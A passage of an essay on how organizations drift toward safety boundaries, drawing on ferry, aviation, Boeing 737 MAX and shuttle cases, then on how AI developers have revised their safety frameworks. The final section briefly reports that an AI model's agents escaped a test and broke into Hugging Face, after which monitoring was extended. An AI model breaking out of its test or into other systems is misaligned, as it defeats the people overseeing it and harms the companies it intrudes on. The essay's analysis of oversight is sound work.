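Layers also make one person's safe limit depend on what other people have done. Rasmussen's main example was the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see the doors from the bridge.

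Rasmussen traced the accident to the actions of several separate groups. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies had routines that led to excess loads, and passenger managers let too many people aboard. All of this made the ship less stable. Operations managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently because the berth was unlike the one at Calais. The ramp there could not reach the upper vehicle deck at high tide, so crews filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. Time pressure and the company's standing orders affected how the captain planned and how the crew worked, and some of their rules of thumb were unsafe.

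None of these decisions would have capsized a ship that was otherwise in good order. The people letting a few more passengers aboard had no reason to think about ballast tanks, and the people assigning ships to ports had no reason to think about overloaded trucks. Each group could know how far it had departed from the plan, but not how much of the safety margin the others had already used up. An investigator can piece the decisions together afterwards, with the advantage of knowing the outcome.

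Rasmussen read the court reports on several other disasters in the same way, including the chemical accidents at Flixborough and Bhopal and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. He thought that in each case competition had moved the whole organization toward an accident, and that the accident was not simply a coincidence of independent errors. This explanation fits a ferry company better than Chernobyl, a state-run Soviet plant with no competitors, although production pressure can exist without a market.

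Outside bodies that oversee safety can drift too. Rasmussen studied accidents to supertankers and ferries and described how competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had weakened the insurers and national authorities that might have insisted on safety. Shipowners also influenced the classification societies, the private organizations that certify ships. Regulators also struggle to keep up because technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law. American agencies typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, so even a regulator under no commercial pressure might be enforcing a boundary that had since moved.

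### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters were part of the same operation, and an Air Force radar plane was there to control the airspace. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organizations, attributed the accident to what he called *practical drift*, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure.

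Practical drift starts when planners write rules for units that must work closely together. On most days the units hardly depend on one another, and some of the rules get in the way, so each unit adapts them to its own job. The adaptations work well, sometimes for years. Then a situation arises in which the units do depend on one another, and each expects the others to follow the original rules.

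In northern Iraq, written orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters had long been going in first. On the day of the accident, the helicopters were using a different radio frequency from the fighters and transmitting the identification code for flights outside the zone. As a result, the fighter pilots were not expecting the helicopters, could not hear them or identify them electronically, and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters.

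Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* contrasts Rasmussen's explanation, in which economic and workload pressures push work toward the boundary, with Snook's, in which local units break away from a central design. In Snook's account, the danger comes from the mismatch between units rather than from how far any one of them has moved. A safety inspector who visited only the helicopter unit might have found a sensible routine that had never caused trouble. Even without pressure to cut costs, practical drift can arise from a rule that suits the planner better than the person doing the work.

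Practice can also move back toward the rules. Baron (2016), in *The Safety Space and Practical Drift*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes airlines as moving in both directions, sometimes within a short time, between an accident and a baseline where everyone follows the rules. The baseline is more doubtful because, as Rasmussen stressed, rule writers cannot foresee every local condition, so strict compliance is not always the safest way to work.

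### Drift into failure

Dekker started from the pressures Rasmussen described and asked why experience fails to correct them. He argued that feedback on efficiency is much better than feedback on safety. An airline can measure an early arrival to the minute, and customers like it, but nobody can measure how much safety the crew gave up to achieve it. If the aircraft landed safely, the decision seems to have been safe. Dekker describes this as borrowing from safety without knowing the size of the debt. Each success then becomes the starting point for the next small step toward the boundary.

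The steps also change what counts as an incident. At Alaska Airlines, missing a scheduled check for wear in the tail mechanism might have counted as an incident before 1985. By 1996 the official schedule allowed a much longer gap between checks, so there was nothing to report. A reporting system that compares work with the current rules will miss this change, because the rules have changed along with the practice.

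By 1997, when mechanics last checked wear on the aircraft that crashed in 2000, little was left to stop the drift. They found that the play between the screw and the nut was 0.040 inch, the maximum allowed. The rules were unclear about whether to replace the parts, and the maintenance base had none in stock. Six days and several shift changes later, a second check gave a better reading. The notes for the next shift read "So far so good", and the airline returned the aircraft to service.

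The second reading was weak evidence. The airline had only one fixture for taking the measurement, which it had made itself. The fixture did not come close to the manufacturer's specification, and the airline's checks often gave widely varying results. When two readings from an unreliable instrument disagree, the cautious choice is to act on the worse one. But the mechanics were used to varying readings, so a better second result would not have seemed suspicious.

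### What the simulations add

Rasmussen's diagram has directions but no scales, so nobody can use it to measure how close an airline is to the boundary or how fast it is moving. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, describes two obstacles to measuring this in software operations. First, many useful measurements are shares of a total, such as the share of engineers' effort that goes to each task. When one share rises, others must fall, so a harmless trade-off can look like growing risk. Second, software systems change so often that a way of monitoring them can be out of date before a rare failure tests it.

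Researchers who simulate drift avoid the measurement problem by assuming the numbers. Most use *system dynamics*, in which they write equations for quantities that build up or drain away, such as trust or risk, and a computer calculates how these affect one another over time. The results can show what follows from a theory, but not that the theory is true.

Morrison and Wears (2021) simulated Rasmussen's diagram by reducing it to one vertical line, with safer operation at the top, and merging the boundaries for cost and workload. Safety pressure pushes the operating point up, efficiency pressure pushes it down, and temporary excursions take it closer to the safety boundary. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) describe and extend the simulation in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*.

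Safety pressure and efficiency pressure can both change in ways that speed up the drift. If an excursion crosses the accepted line without an accident, the line moves down and safety pressure weakens. Efficiency pressure grows as managers get used to the efficiency they have recently achieved and start to demand it. Morrison and Wears ran the simulation under various scenarios and reproduced the behavior Rasmussen had described, including organizations that keep working close to the limit at very high risk of a catastrophe. This result was not guaranteed, since safety pressure could have outweighed efficiency pressure. It shows that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce his conclusion, but not that real organizations meet them.

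Nizar and colleagues adapted the simulation to shipping companies, whose managers work ashore while the crew works at sea. They made workload a separate pressure. When managers demand more efficiency, the crew has more to do and takes more shortcuts. The simulation compared a scenario in which managers did not see these shortcuts with one in which they saw them and adjusted the pressure in response. The table shows the average number of accidents in 100 runs of each scenario.

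| Simulated period | Managers do not see shortcuts | Managers see shortcuts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

The percentages depend on invented units and untested assumptions, so no shipping company should expect a 40 percent improvement. The direction of the effect is plausible, but it also follows from how the researchers set up the simulation. More surprisingly, well-informed managers still had about one accident every two years; they could see the crew's shortcuts, but the pressure for efficiency remained.

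Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, put more emphasis on the regulator. Their simulation follows a complex technology, such as a type of aircraft, through its life. Early failures are frequent, and engineers learn from them. As failures become rarer, people take the success at fixing common faults as evidence that the system is also safe from rare ones. The regulator comes to trust the operator and agrees to reduce the measures that would keep a dangerous event from becoming a disaster, while the operator gradually gives more priority to productivity. With few failures to prompt revisions, safety standards stop improving and slowly go out of date as the technology and its uses change.

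The simulation's documentation, *Supplement S1*, lists 43 adjustable numbers, with values chosen to make the results resemble disasters such as the Alaska Airlines crash. In the standard run, a whistleblower speaks out in month 52, but a disaster follows around month 63. Bhardwaj and Akkermans raised and lowered each number by 10 percent. In all 24 runs that changed the twelve most influential numbers, the disaster still happened, although its timing and severity varied. Cutting the normal level of cooperation between regulator and operator from 0.5 to 0.4 did not prevent the disaster, but cutting it to 0.3 or less prevented it within the ten simulated years.

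These results make disaster look more inevitable than the evidence warrants. In the simulation, safety standards always decay, and a disaster occurs whenever its likelihood exceeds the capacity to prevent it. Chance plays no part. Changing one number by 10 percent does not alter these rules. The result about cooperation is more useful because it distinguishes preventing failures from surviving them. When cooperation was low, incidents kept happening, but the operator had enough protection left to absorb them.

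After the Columbia accident, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) modelled safety decisions in NASA's shuttle program in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. Their first, simple version produced a cycle in which successful flights led to complacency and cuts in safety work, and risk rose for years without anyone noticing. They concluded that an organization should examine its safety most carefully when it seems to be doing best.

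A larger version of the simulation included the independent technical authority that NASA was then setting up to make decisions about safety. Dulac and colleagues ran this version 200 times, varying the numbers describing the authority by up to 30 percent. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, though complacency slowly made it less effective. In the rest, the authority lost credibility, risk rose quickly, and accidents became frequent. The tendency to drift persisted in this simulation, but a strong enough counterforce could hold it off.

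They also found that a growing number of waivers was a late warning sign, because it became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation gave earlier warning, but that number can also be low because nobody is reporting problems.

### A worked illustration

Two small calculations show how drift can arise from simple rules and how a good record can hide it. The numbers are invented for illustration.

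Suppose an organization reduces its safety margin by a small amount, a, after every success and increases it by a larger amount, b, after every failure. If a fraction f of operations fail, the average change in the margin per operation is bf − a(1 − f). The margin stops moving, on average, when this equals zero, which happens at a failure rate of:

f = a / (a + b)

As long as a thinner margin causes more failures, the organization will settle near this rate. When failures are rarer, the many small reductions outweigh the occasional increase and the margin shrinks, and when they are more common, the margin grows. If b is 99 times a, the organization fails about once in 100 operations. To hold the rate at 1 in 10,000, it would have to undo the reductions from 9,999 successes after each failure.

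The formula does not include how bad a failure is, so a bakery that burns a loaf and an airline that loses an aircraft will settle at the same failure rate if they respond in the same proportion. An airline would respond far more strongly to a crash, but the response has to be thousands of times larger than the everyday reductions, and it has to last. It also comes too late to help the passengers and sometimes too late to save the airline.

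Responding to near misses can greatly reduce the disaster rate. Suppose there are 19 near misses for every disaster, and the organization responds as strongly to a near miss as to a disaster. With b at 99 times a, one operation in 100 will trigger a response, but only one response in 20 will follow a disaster, so disasters will occur once in 2,000 operations. If people normalize near misses and treat them as successes, the margin will shrink until disasters occur once in 100 operations, 20 times as often, even though the pressure to cut the margin has not changed.

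The second calculation concerns an organization that drifts without any correction. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows by about 5 percent with each operation, or more exactly by a factor of e^0.05. The risk at operation n is then 0.0001 × e^(0.05n). Adding up the risks gives the chance of reaching operation n without a disaster, which is approximately:

exp[−0.002 × (e^(0.05n) − 1)]

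This falls to one-half at about operation 117. The table compares the actual risk with the 95 percent upper bound that someone would calculate from the clean record if they wrongly assumed the risk had stayed constant.

| Operation | Actual risk per operation | Chance of a clean record so far | Upper bound assuming constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12% | 98% | 5.8% |
| 80 | 0.55% | 90% | 3.7% |
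| 100 | 1.5% | 74% | 3.0% |
| 117 | 3.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 130 | 6.7% | 26% | 2.3% |

For the first hundred or so operations, the upper bound is well above the actual risk, but it falls as the record gets longer. The actual risk passes the bound at about operation 112. By operation 117 the risk is 3.5 percent, about 350 times what it was at the start, but a careful analyst with a perfect record would put it at no more than 2.5 percent. The average risk over all 117 operations was only about 0.6 percent, so the bound is correct for that average but too low for the next operation.

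In this illustration, halving the growth rate of the risk delays disaster more than making the original design ten times safer. If the risk began at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster would reach 50 percent at about operation 163 instead of about operation 117. If the risk began at 1 in 10,000 but grew at 2.5 percent, half the original rate, that chance would reach 50 percent at about operation 206.

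Steady growth with no correction is the least realistic part of the example. Real organizations usually move in uneven steps, as Alaska Airlines did, and often have near misses that could prompt them to stop.

### When a smaller margin is sound

Safety margins take time and money to maintain, and some are larger than they need to be. In the Alaska Airlines case, the manufacturer recommended checking the tail mechanism for wear every 3,600 flight hours. In 1985 the airline checked it at every major inspection, which came every 2,500 hours, and Dekker acknowledges that this kept aircraft on the ground more than necessary. Extending the interval to 3,600 hours would have been a reasonable way to save money within the manufacturer's advice. But the airline moved the check to every second inspection, which made the interval 5,000 hours and reduced the margin too much.

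Rasmussen also argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin that will decay. People tend to adapt to an added margin, and he gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. A driver who trusts the brakes may drive faster and follow more closely. The new design may then be more dangerous than the old one if it leaves less room to recover or fails more abruptly. Managers under pressure will also be tempted to use up a margin that seems excessive, and nobody can predict which part of it will go first.

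The argument depends on people knowing where the boundary is, which is harder for some hazards than for others. For common accidents at work, such as falls, companies can count injuries and see whether their precautions are working. Airlines and hotels learn mostly by investigating individual crashes and fires. Designers of nuclear plants cannot rely on learning from meltdowns, so they have to predict what would cause one. Rasmussen thought such predictions could identify the conditions for safe operation in tightly engineered plants, but he considered the problem unsolved for less structured work.

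His own account of layered defences also limits the argument. On the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the safe way to leave port depended on the ship's load, the berth and the ballast, which different people controlled. A boundary that one of them had measured correctly could move when another changed something. People can also find it hard to tell whether they know where a boundary is or only believe they do. Thiokol's calculated maximum for O-ring erosion had seemed precise until the erosion of a nozzle O-ring exceeded it in April 1985.

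## How strong the evidence for drift is outside NASA

Outside NASA, there is fair evidence that everyday practice drifts from written procedure when nobody checks it. The evidence that this drift causes disasters is weaker, because most researchers started from a disaster and looked backward for its causes.

### What the cross-industry review counted

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases for papers that used the phrases "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization". They found 147 papers and kept 33, after removing those on other subjects, those they could not obtain and those that discussed only the shuttle. Fourteen of the 33 are about healthcare. Nine are about oil and gas, chemicals and other process industries, including only one about nuclear power. Three are about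 rail and two about aviation.

Sedlar and colleagues read the papers for recurring themes, such as production pressure, leadership and a lack of bad consequences, and drew a diagram of how the themes connect. Their counts are of papers that discussed a theme, not of organizations that drifted. Thirteen of the papers are conceptual articles, seven are case studies, and eight are analyses of incident reports, insurance claims or earlier literature. The remaining five are based on new interviews or observations. One person did all the coding, and nobody scored the papers for quality. Sedlar and colleagues call their model "preliminary and untested".

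Barkett and colleagues overstate the review when they say it found "consistent evidence" of the same dynamics in every sector. Authors who use the phrase "normalization of deviance" usually think they have seen it, so a search for the phrase will mostly find papers that report it. The sectors also differ on a central point. Eight of the nine process-industry papers discussed people getting used to a risk, but only three of the 14 healthcare papers did. Some of the healthcare examples are simple workarounds, such as staff skipping a barcode check because the scanner is broken.

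The most useful studies in the review looked at ordinary work. In one, researchers observed train driving and held interviews and group exercises with 28 participants. On some journeys, drivers routinely passed one caution signal after another without ever getting a clear one. Over time they had come to read the signals in ways that let trains run faster, which made passing a stop signal more likely. The researchers found this drift without waiting for a crash, but their study cannot show how often such habits lead to one.

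### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has become a standard example of drift. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's new, larger engines changed how it handled. The software tilted the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail, when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

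The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing gave the MCAS software more control over the aircraft's stabilizer. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers and limited its movement of the stabilizer to 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

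The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, on an Air Force tanker, used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick. In its hazard assessment for the 737 MAX, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic".

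Boeing engineers did ask the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting a week later decided not to redesign the software for a faulty sensor, reasoning that other systems would react to the failure and that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison.

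The FAA was handing more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans. It had kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated those too in the last few months before certifying the aircraft in March 2017. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities note that most regulators delegate such work and that delegation need not compromise safety. In this case, they concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. They also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the delegated work.

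Several parts of this history fit drift. MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive", in the words of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, while some of the safety documents still described the earlier version. The rules for certifying a modified aircraft handled separate changes well but their cumulative effect poorly. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed how Boeing had presented MCAS and found gaps in the information but no breach of the rules, according to a draft that the committee's staff read. Similarly, in Dekker's account of Alaska Airlines, the regulator had accepted the longer maintenance intervals.

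Other parts fit a plain design error better. The software's authority grew mainly in one large jump. Boeing also settled the design before any airline had flown the aircraft, so there was no run of harmless flights to make the danger seem normal. Letting one sensor trigger a powerful system was a mistake by ordinary engineering standards, and the FAA (2021) listed it first among the aircraft's safety issues, followed by the repeated commands. The one clear near miss came the day before the Indonesian crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it.

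There is also evidence of concealment. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". In 2016, on the day managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company omit MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. Boeing never gave the FAA the ten-second test result, but no rule required it to.

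Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw this on test flights. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did not settle whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone about MCAS or only showed poor judgment. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, and the international experts agreed with the report about the outdated documents and the FAA's poor grasp of MCAS.

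The Boeing case is good evidence that commercial pressure and weak outside checks can let a dangerous design through, but it does little to support normalization in Vaughan's sense. Boeing's engineers raised a danger and then dismissed it by reasoning about a new design, not because they had seen the fault recur without harm.

### Objections to the theory

One objection is that hindsight makes past decisions look like a steady decline toward an accident. Investigators know how events ended and can pick out the decisions that led there. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, illustrates how much choice they have with the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft toward mountains.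 Nobody disputes these two events, but Leveson lists seven sufficient explanations for the link between them, including haste, poor training, and a chart that labelled the beacon differently from the computer.

Anyone describing drift has to choose where to start the story and which decisions to include. Leveson describes the 1984 Bhopal disaster as the end of a series of cost cuts, in which the plant's owners shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff until any slip could cause a major accident. Someone who started earlier, or included decisions that made the plant safer, might see a less steady decline in safety.

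The best reply to the charge that investigators invented the trend is to use records that people made before the accident. Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals would be the same if Flight 261 had landed safely. But investigators may still have selected the trend. They looked at the greasing schedule because a greased part had failed, and an airline has many other schedules that may have stayed the same or become stricter.

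A second objection, from Perrow, is that researchers seldom study organizations that relaxed their standards and had no accident. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 chemical plants have a serious accident, and investigators find that nine of the ten had relaxed a safety standard beforehand. Whether this is evidence that relaxing standards makes accidents more likely depends on how many of the other 990 plants had also relaxed one. The table shows two possibilities, using invented numbers.

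| Plants without an accident that had relaxed a standard | Accident rate if a plant relaxed a standard | Accident rate if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 990 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| 800 of 990 | 1.1% | 0.52% |

Plants that relaxed a standard were about 20 times as likely to have an accident in the first case, but only about twice as likely in the second. Someone who studied only the ten accidents could not tell the two cases apart. Defenders of the theory reply that detailed case studies are meant to show how drift works, not how common or dangerous it is. That is reasonable, but it means a manager cannot learn from any number of disaster studies how much a relaxed standard adds to the risk.

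A third objection is that the theory can explain any outcome. If an organization relaxes a rule, people can say that it drifted if it has an accident, and that it is still drifting but has been lucky so far if it doesn't. Warning signs before a disaster fit Turner's and Vaughan's accounts, and an absence of warning signs fits Dekker's. The objection is fair when people use drift only to interpret the past. It is less fair to more specific claims that data could show to be false, such as the claim that adherence to procedures declines between inspections and recovers after them.

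### Evidence that does not start from an accident

Inspection records provide a test of that claim. In *Decay, shock, and renewal* (2012), Anand, Gray and Siemsen used data from repeated US Food and Drug Administration inspections to study how well drug factories around the world kept to their quality routines. They found a widespread tendency for adherence to decay over time. Inspections halted the decay, and acquisitions seemed to do so too, but mergers seemed to cause it. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's summary, the drift occurred even though the industry is strictly regulated and depends on consistent products.

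This is the best evidence for drift outside NASA, because the researchers followed factories over time and did not choose them for having had a disaster. Factories differed a great deal in how much their routines decayed, so decay is common but not inevitable. The study supports the theory's claim that practice slips, but it provides little evidence about disasters or normalization. Departing from a quality routine is much less serious than approaching an explosion, and inspection data cannot show whether staff had noticed a danger and explained it away.

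Healthcare provides some evidence that the same failures recur in different places. Wiig et al., in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, point to inquiries into maternity services in England that repeatedly found similar problems, even though families and staff had given warnings. This matches Turner's observation that insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders. But officials set up those inquiries because care had gone badly, so the evidence has the same selection problem as studies of accidents.

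### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers also disagree about whether an organization can hold its safety margin for decades. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a catastrophe however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and they are "tightly coupled", which means trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Backups may not help, because they make a system more complicated. In Leveson's example, an experimental NASA aircraft had two versions of its control software, and every software problem in its flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions.

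In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began studying organizations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. They observed daily work on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant, where serious accidents were rare given the danger. They attributed this to constant training, backup people and equipment, close attention to small errors, and letting the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in a crisis. Their view became known as high-reliability theory.

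The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The weapons had never exploded by accident, which seemed to support high-reliability theory. But Sagan found a record of close calls, and he found that military organizations had often failed to learn from them because doing so would have hurt their interests. He concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better.

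High-reliability research has the opposite selection problem from accident studies, because researchers chose organizations with good records. A good record is evidence of skill in frequent operations, such as landing aircraft on a carrier, but even decades without a rare disaster, such as a nuclear meltdown, may reflect luck. Perrow's theory is hard to test because it does not predict how long a catastrophe should take to occur.

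If Perrow is right, an organization can have a disaster without having relaxed anything, so a disaster alone is not evidence of drift. Perrow attributed the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to complexity and tight coupling, while Barkett and colleagues emphasize years of minor faults that operators had handled with improvised workarounds. Both accounts fit the facts, so researchers would have to compare the plant with similar ones where operators improvised less to find out how much the workarounds mattered. The drug-factory data favor the more hopeful view that outside checks can stop routines from decaying, but they do not test Perrow's claim about catastrophes.

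### Telling drift from learning

Organizations should relax some standards as they learn more, so a looser standard is not in itself a sign of drift. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at what came before each change. Changes that follow new safety information, such as a test result or an incident, would suggest learning, while changes that follow commercial events, such as a rival's new product, would suggest drift.

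This test is useful because researchers can apply it without waiting for a disaster. But in a fast-moving industry, almost any change will come soon after some competitor's announcement, so timing alone is weak evidence that one caused the other. Researchers would need to decide in advance which events count and how close in time they must be, and to include cases where standards became stricter or stayed the same. Ideally, the people classifying the changes would not know what events preceded each one.

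The 737 MAX shows why timing alone is not enough. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after test pilots reported a handling problem. That report was new safety information, so judged by timing alone, the change would count as learning. Boeing's mistake came afterward, when it did not consistently update its safety analyses for the new version and did not test how pilots would cope with all the alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

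A second question is whether anyone predicted the effect of the change and then checked the prediction. Feynman set a similar condition for flying with cracked turbine blades, which was a tested model of how cracks grow. An airline that wanted to grease a part less often could estimate how much faster the threads would wear, measure them on a few aircraft, and return to the old interval if the wear exceeded the estimate. Alaska Airlines neither predicted the effect of its change nor checked a prediction. It lengthened its greasing interval in 1987 because the gap between general checks had grown, not because it had new information about wear, and it also came to measure wear less often.

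The two questions can have different answers. A company may relax a rule for commercial reasons and still test the effect properly, in which case the change may be safe. Or it may respond to real safety information but check nothing, as Boeing largely did. Outsiders can judge a change much better if the organization wrote down beforehand what it expected to happen and what result would make it restore the old standard. Researchers could then ask the same questions about other organizations, including AI companies, before anything has gone wrong.

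## Whether AI developers are lowering their own safety standards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each rewritten their safety frameworks since 2023, loosening some rules and tightening others. The most important rules they loosened cover when a company would hold back a model, and the companies usually justified these changes by pointing to what competitors might do. This is fair evidence of drift but weaker evidence of normalization, because the companies seldom claimed that a danger had turned out to be smaller than they first thought.

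### The argument that developers are drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind earlier disasters are now present in AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Their evidence is stronger for some than for others.

They trace production pressure to competition among a handful of companies and to rivalry between the United States and China. They think this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who want to delay a release must justify the delay. Most of the work they cite for this is theory about technology races and contains no records of actual release decisions. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, made a similar complaint about a company blog post on safety, which he said leaned toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible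 evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His complaint is evidence of how OpenAI described its thinking, not of how it decided on any release.

False assurance arises when a model passes its tests and is released without a disaster, which seems to confirm that both the model and the tests are sound. Each safe release then makes it harder to demand more of the next one. Barkett and colleagues cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a sign that the worry is no longer hypothetical. An escape during a test is evidence that the danger is real, but it does not show that past success had made anyone complacent.

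As an example of structural secrecy, the paper points out that safety and product teams work separately and have different incentives, so a warning may never reach the people who decide on a release. Its evidence is a series of public resignations, including that of Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, in 2024. Several of the people who left described standards eroding as one release after another passed with nothing visibly going wrong. This testimony is the closest the paper comes to direct evidence of normalization. However, people who leave in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and when managers hear a researcher's warning and overrule it, the problem is not structural secrecy.

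The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Developers write their own rules, run the tests and decide whether a model has passed. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX. The comparison is good, but "erosion" implies that oversight used to be stronger. That was true for Boeing, because the FAA had authority over the company and delegated some of it back. AI developers started with almost no outside supervision, and some of them let in more outside assessors during 2026.

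Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". The resignations and the revised frameworks would look much the same if companies were learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that researchers compare successive revisions of the frameworks. Normalization should make the language more permissive and the clauses about competitors more entrenched, while learning should leave the capability thresholds "qualified or strengthened". They did not make this comparison themselves. The prediction about thresholds is also imprecise, because a company can qualify a threshold to get around it.

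### How the frameworks have changed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set a level at which a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, calls for stronger safeguards.

The table lists major changes, the developer's reason for each, and what had happened just before it. The last column is meant to help distinguish learning from drift.

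| Developer and date | Old rule | New rule | Developer's reason | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 (looser) | Repeat capability tests after three months of further development | Repeat them after six months | Avoiding rushed, lower-quality tests | Anthropic had finished one set of tests three days late |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (stricter) | Security levels not matched to particular capabilities | A recommended security level for each dangerous capability | Experience with the first version and advice from outside experts | Google and other companies had promised governments in 2024 to publish such frameworks |
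| OpenAI, April 2025 (looser) | Persuasion tracked as a possible catastrophic risk | Persuasion left to usage rules and other policies | It did not fit the new criteria for severe harm | Rivals had released strong models, and the press had reported that OpenAI was cutting testing time |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (looser) | No allowance for what rivals do | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | OpenAI's own model would then add little risk | As above |
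| Anthropic, May 2025 (looser) | The next tier of security covered more threats from insiders | Sophisticated insiders excluded | Presented as a change of scope | The first model to need that tier was about a week from release |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (stricter) | Standard safeguards on every released model | Stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons | Tests of the new model |
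| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (stricter) | No threshold for harmful manipulation | A new threshold, and safety reviews for some large internal uses | Its own research on manipulation | Recent Gemini models had reached early-warning levels in tests |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (looser) | Hold back a model if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only under narrower conditions, and publish regular risk reports | Stopping alone would not help if others carried on | A $30 billion funding round and a dispute with the Pentagon |
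| OpenAI, August 2026 (stricter) | Automated monitoring of some training and testing | Monitoring of all training and testing in which the more capable models use tools | The Hugging Face break-in | The Hugging Face break-in |

The stricter changes mostly followed safety information. OpenAI extended its monitoring because its agents had broken into another company. In 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because of its test results. In July of that year, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, although it had no definite proof that the model had reached that level. For both models, the company accepted the burden of proof and added safeguards because it could not show that the model was safe without them.

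Two of the changes that loosened Anthropic's policy resemble the way NASA widened its limits. Anthropic missed a deadline by three days, nothing bad followed, and the next version of the policy doubled the time allowed. The stated reason was sensible, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous capability, but the extension was much longer than the delay required. The change to the rule on insiders is more troubling, because Anthropic narrowed a security requirement about a week before it first had to meet it, much as NASA set the running time for turbine blades at the point where inspectors had found cracks. However, Anthropic could have avoided the requirement altogether by declaring that the model fell below the threshold, and it did not.

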